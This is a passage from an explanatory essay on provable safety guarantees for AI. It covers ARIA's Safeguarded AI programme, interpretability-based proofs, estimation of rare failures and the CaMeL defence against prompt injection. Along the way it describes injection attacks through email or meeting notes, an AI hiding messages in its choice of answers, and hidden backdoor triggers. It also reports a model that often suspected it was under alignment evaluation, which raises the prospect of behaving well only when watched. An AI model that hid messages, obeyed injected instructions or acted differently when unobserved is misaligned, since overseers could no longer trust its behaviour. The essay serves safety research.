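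Finally, Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough if a simple, trusted backup controller is ready to take over. The advanced AI stays in charge only while the verifier can show that, after the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. A drone could fly towards a wall under this rule as long as it still had room to brake. The rule works only if the backup can still reach a safe state, which it can't do once an agent has sent a secret to a stranger.

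Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. She also largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason formally about the weights of large models. She recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Some critics think this concession gives up too much. One commenter, who had turned down co-authorship of the 2024 paper, complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood areas to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show that they are needed. The commenter called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another asked how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology, which a manipulative AI might exploit. Ammann's post partly answers this. If the verifier also proves that a solution is the only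 correct one, the AI can't hide a message in its choice of solution. It can only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A thousand uses could still convey a thousand bits, and many tasks, such as writing a letter, have no single correct solution.

### What ARIA has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up. In April 2025, nine teams began developing quantitative safety guarantees for AI in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing (University of Oxford, 2025).

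The plan changed within a year. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. The programme had been about to fund a team to train specialised AI to write models and proofs, but ARIA cancelled the funding competition because he now expected general models to acquire most of those abilities anyway.

*Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan that Ammann wrote as the programme's new director, explains that the £18 million for that work went to software tools instead. The original plan had also aimed at a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, states that progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".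 A gatekeeper is of little use against openly available AI, because anyone can run it without one.

ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it was funding eight projects by autumn 2026. One earlier team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mathematicians and computer scientists who are developing languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and who aim to produce a dissertation-length definition. ARIA had not yet announced an AI system in everyday use with a quantitative safety guarantee, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

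Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because engineers can specify much of what they want from software and can rewrite a program until a proof works. About a decade ago, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a project that put formally verified software in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. People had to do most of that work by hand. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) describes the larger goal as "far from a solved problem".

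### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Some researchers still try to prove things about the network itself that hold for all inputs, rather than only for those in a ball around one input. They use mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

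The networks learned a simple method: they give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number. If the largest number is 50 and the others are all 48, the 50 gets 80% of the attention. If the others are all 49, it gets only 53%, so the hardest cases are those where the other numbers are close to the largest.

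Gross and colleagues used this explanation to shorten the proof. One strategy examines only inputs with at most three different numbers and derives a bound for all the others from them. Further strategies use more of the explanation and check still less:

| Proof | Computer operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Examine only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
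| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The later proofs lose much more, because the explanation isn't quite complete. The networks also contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these. As with the changes to the panda, that combination is far more damaging than a typical random one.

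As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, such proofs also test the explanation, since a more faithful account of the network gives a tighter guarantee. But people had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers in terms of one shared set of features. The error in the description grows from layer to layer:

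error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

If each layer has a Lipschitz constant K of 10 and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound exceeds 11 after four layers. The method gives meaningful bounds for some single layers of a language model with 33 million parameters, but not for the whole model. Part of the new error comes from interactions between features, and a training penalty reduced that part. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit of one layer preserved 63% of what the full description preserved, compared with 10% without the penalty.

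*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with larger, pretrained transformers and certifies internal behaviour, such as which words an attention head focuses on most. These certificates could help show that a model keeps using the same mechanism, but each again covers only a limited neighbourhood of one input.

The task of finding the largest of four numbers also has a perfect specification, but nobody has an equally short description of the algorithm a large language model should run.

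### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, hopes to replace proofs with good estimates. An estimate can assume that small irregularities mostly cancel, as they usually do, so it doesn't become useless after a few layers. Gross and colleagues also suggest getting around their problem with guarantees about typical noise.

Ordinary testing can't measure very rare failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center looked for better methods. They chose words that small language models would produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and ran the models about four billion times to measure the true rates. Then they tested which methods could estimate these rates from far fewer runs.

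One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that are likely to produce the word and then corrects for having picked them on purpose. Another extrapolates from how the model's internal values vary on ordinary inputs to the extreme values that would produce the word. Both did better than plain testing, and importance sampling did best.

Extrapolation can estimate the probability of a failure that never appears in the sample. If a failure requires two independent conditions, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs, its probability is one in 100 million. But if somebody has planted a backdoor that makes the two conditions occur together, the true probability may be one in 10,000. Importance sampling, by contrast, has to find inputs close to the failure, and a well-hidden trigger may leave nothing to guide the search. Wu and Hilton conclude that stronger guarantees will need new methods.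 Any such estimate, like the statistical bounds for chatbots, holds only for the assumed source of inputs.

### Guarantees from the code around a model

A third group of researchers proves properties of the ordinary program that surrounds the model, instead of the model itself. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that protects AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

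Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and the agent must look up the details in the meeting notes. CaMeL divides the work:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, with steps such as "find Bob's address in the notes" and "send the document to that address".
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It can't use any tools.
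3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before anything leaves the system, the interpreter checks it against fixed rules, for example that a document may go only to people who already have access to it.

An attacker who has tampered with the notes may get the second model to return a false address. But the attacker can't add a step to the program, and the rule stops the document from going to a stranger. This holds however easily the second model is manipulated, because the guarantee depends on the interpreter and the rules.

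CaMeL's protection moderately reduces task performance. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, CaMeL solved 77%, while an undefended agent solved 84%. This loss is much smaller than the one certified training causes at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, and CaMeL's guarantee covers every injected text, including texts that share no words with known attacks.

CaMeL's guarantee covers only what its rules forbid. If an attacker's email leads the second model to write a false summary, that breaks no rule. Somebody also has to write the rules, and users who must approve too many exceptions may stop reading the requests. A bigger gap for alignment is that CaMeL assumes the first model writes an honest program, so a misaligned model could still do anything the rules allow.

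### What changes when AI finds the proofs

Proofs have become much easier to find. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A small program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the agents.

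This could greatly extend formal verification. The work that made DARPA's helicopter hard to hack was slow mainly because experts had to write the proofs. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker gives an AI better feedback than tests do. An AI can learn to write code that passes the tests and fails elsewhere, but a sound checker won't accept a false proof.

For neural networks the gain may be smaller. No prover can certify a picture that has an adversarial example within the radius, as many pictures do at larger radii. When there is no adversarial example, proving so may take an extremely long argument. Exact verification is NP-complete, so most complexity theorists would expect some true robustness claims to have no short proof in any system. An AI might still find tighter relaxations or better ways to train networks, which would help where present methods certify less robustness than a network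 has.

Even with better provers, people would also still have to write the specification. The exact statement of the Navier–Stokes problem had been public since 2000, so mathematicians knew what a solution would have to show. A faster prover would have proved Lindell's theorem about Bluetooth sooner, but the attack would still have worked. Ammann makes the general point in her 2026 plan that as proof search grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, and people need to check those with particular care.

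AI can help with this too, for instance by finding situations that satisfy a draft specification but that nobody would want. But in her reply to critics, Ammann advised against leaving the modelling entirely to AI, because its mistakes or hidden aims could end up in the world model. A proof based on that model would still pass every check.

### What people conclude from the gap

Some people conclude that developers should test their systems, release them gradually and fix what goes wrong. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) takes roughly this position, describing safety as a science in which people learn from deployment as well as theory. Most engineering has worked this way. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, although they credit the later improvement to better theory.

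This approach needs tests that show how a system will behave when it is not being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, but its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues had warned that tests can hardly rule out the possibility that a system recognises them and behaves well only during them. A proof about the system's weights or the code around it would not have this weakness.

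The alignment researcher Alex Turner questions whether alignment requires worst-case robustness. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), he argues that an agent with good values has no reason to search for situations in which those values would fail. For example, a person who cares about a friend can be fooled by a clever impostor, but doesn't go looking for impostors. On this view, the problem arises when designers build an agent that searches for the plan an imperfect judge will score highest, because such a search tends to find the judge's mistakes.

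Turner's argument is about the agent's own search, so it is less reassuring when outsiders search for failures, as jailbreak writers do. It also assumes that training has produced roughly the right values. A robustness certificate couldn't confirm this assumption, but the weakness of present certificates isn't evidence against it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky asks for more than tests of an AI's behaviour. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he contrasts defending against every attack one can think of with having a short argument for why a system is secure, based on as few assumptions as possible. A company that encrypts its password file has to assume that the encryption key stays secret. If it stores only hashes, from which nobody can easily recover the passwords, it no longer needs that assumption. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people won't get to learn from a failed attempt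 to align a sufficiently powerful AI, because the failure would kill them.

One can infer a warning about certified robustness from these essays, though Yudkowsky doesn't draw it there. Researchers have an exact definition of robustness inside a ball, full access to the network and years of practice, and they still can't certify most ImageNet pictures at an l2 radius of 2. They are presumably much further from a solid argument that a powerful system will act as intended. If errors are irreversible, nobody should count on having such an argument in time. But the lack of a proof doesn't show that a system will fail. Many pictures without a certificate are probably robust, and a system may behave well for reasons nobody can prove.

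Turner and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce good enough values. Certified robustness provides little evidence about that, but more about how soon anyone could prove that a trained model has such values.

The history of cryptography suggests using proof and attack together, with proofs narrowing what testers have to try. Applying this to AI is an inference from the work of Koblitz and Menezes, and it is limited because cryptographers could publish a cipher and wait years while others tried to break it before relying on it, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. ARIA's cybersecurity programme combines the two methods. In 2026, ARIA invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them.
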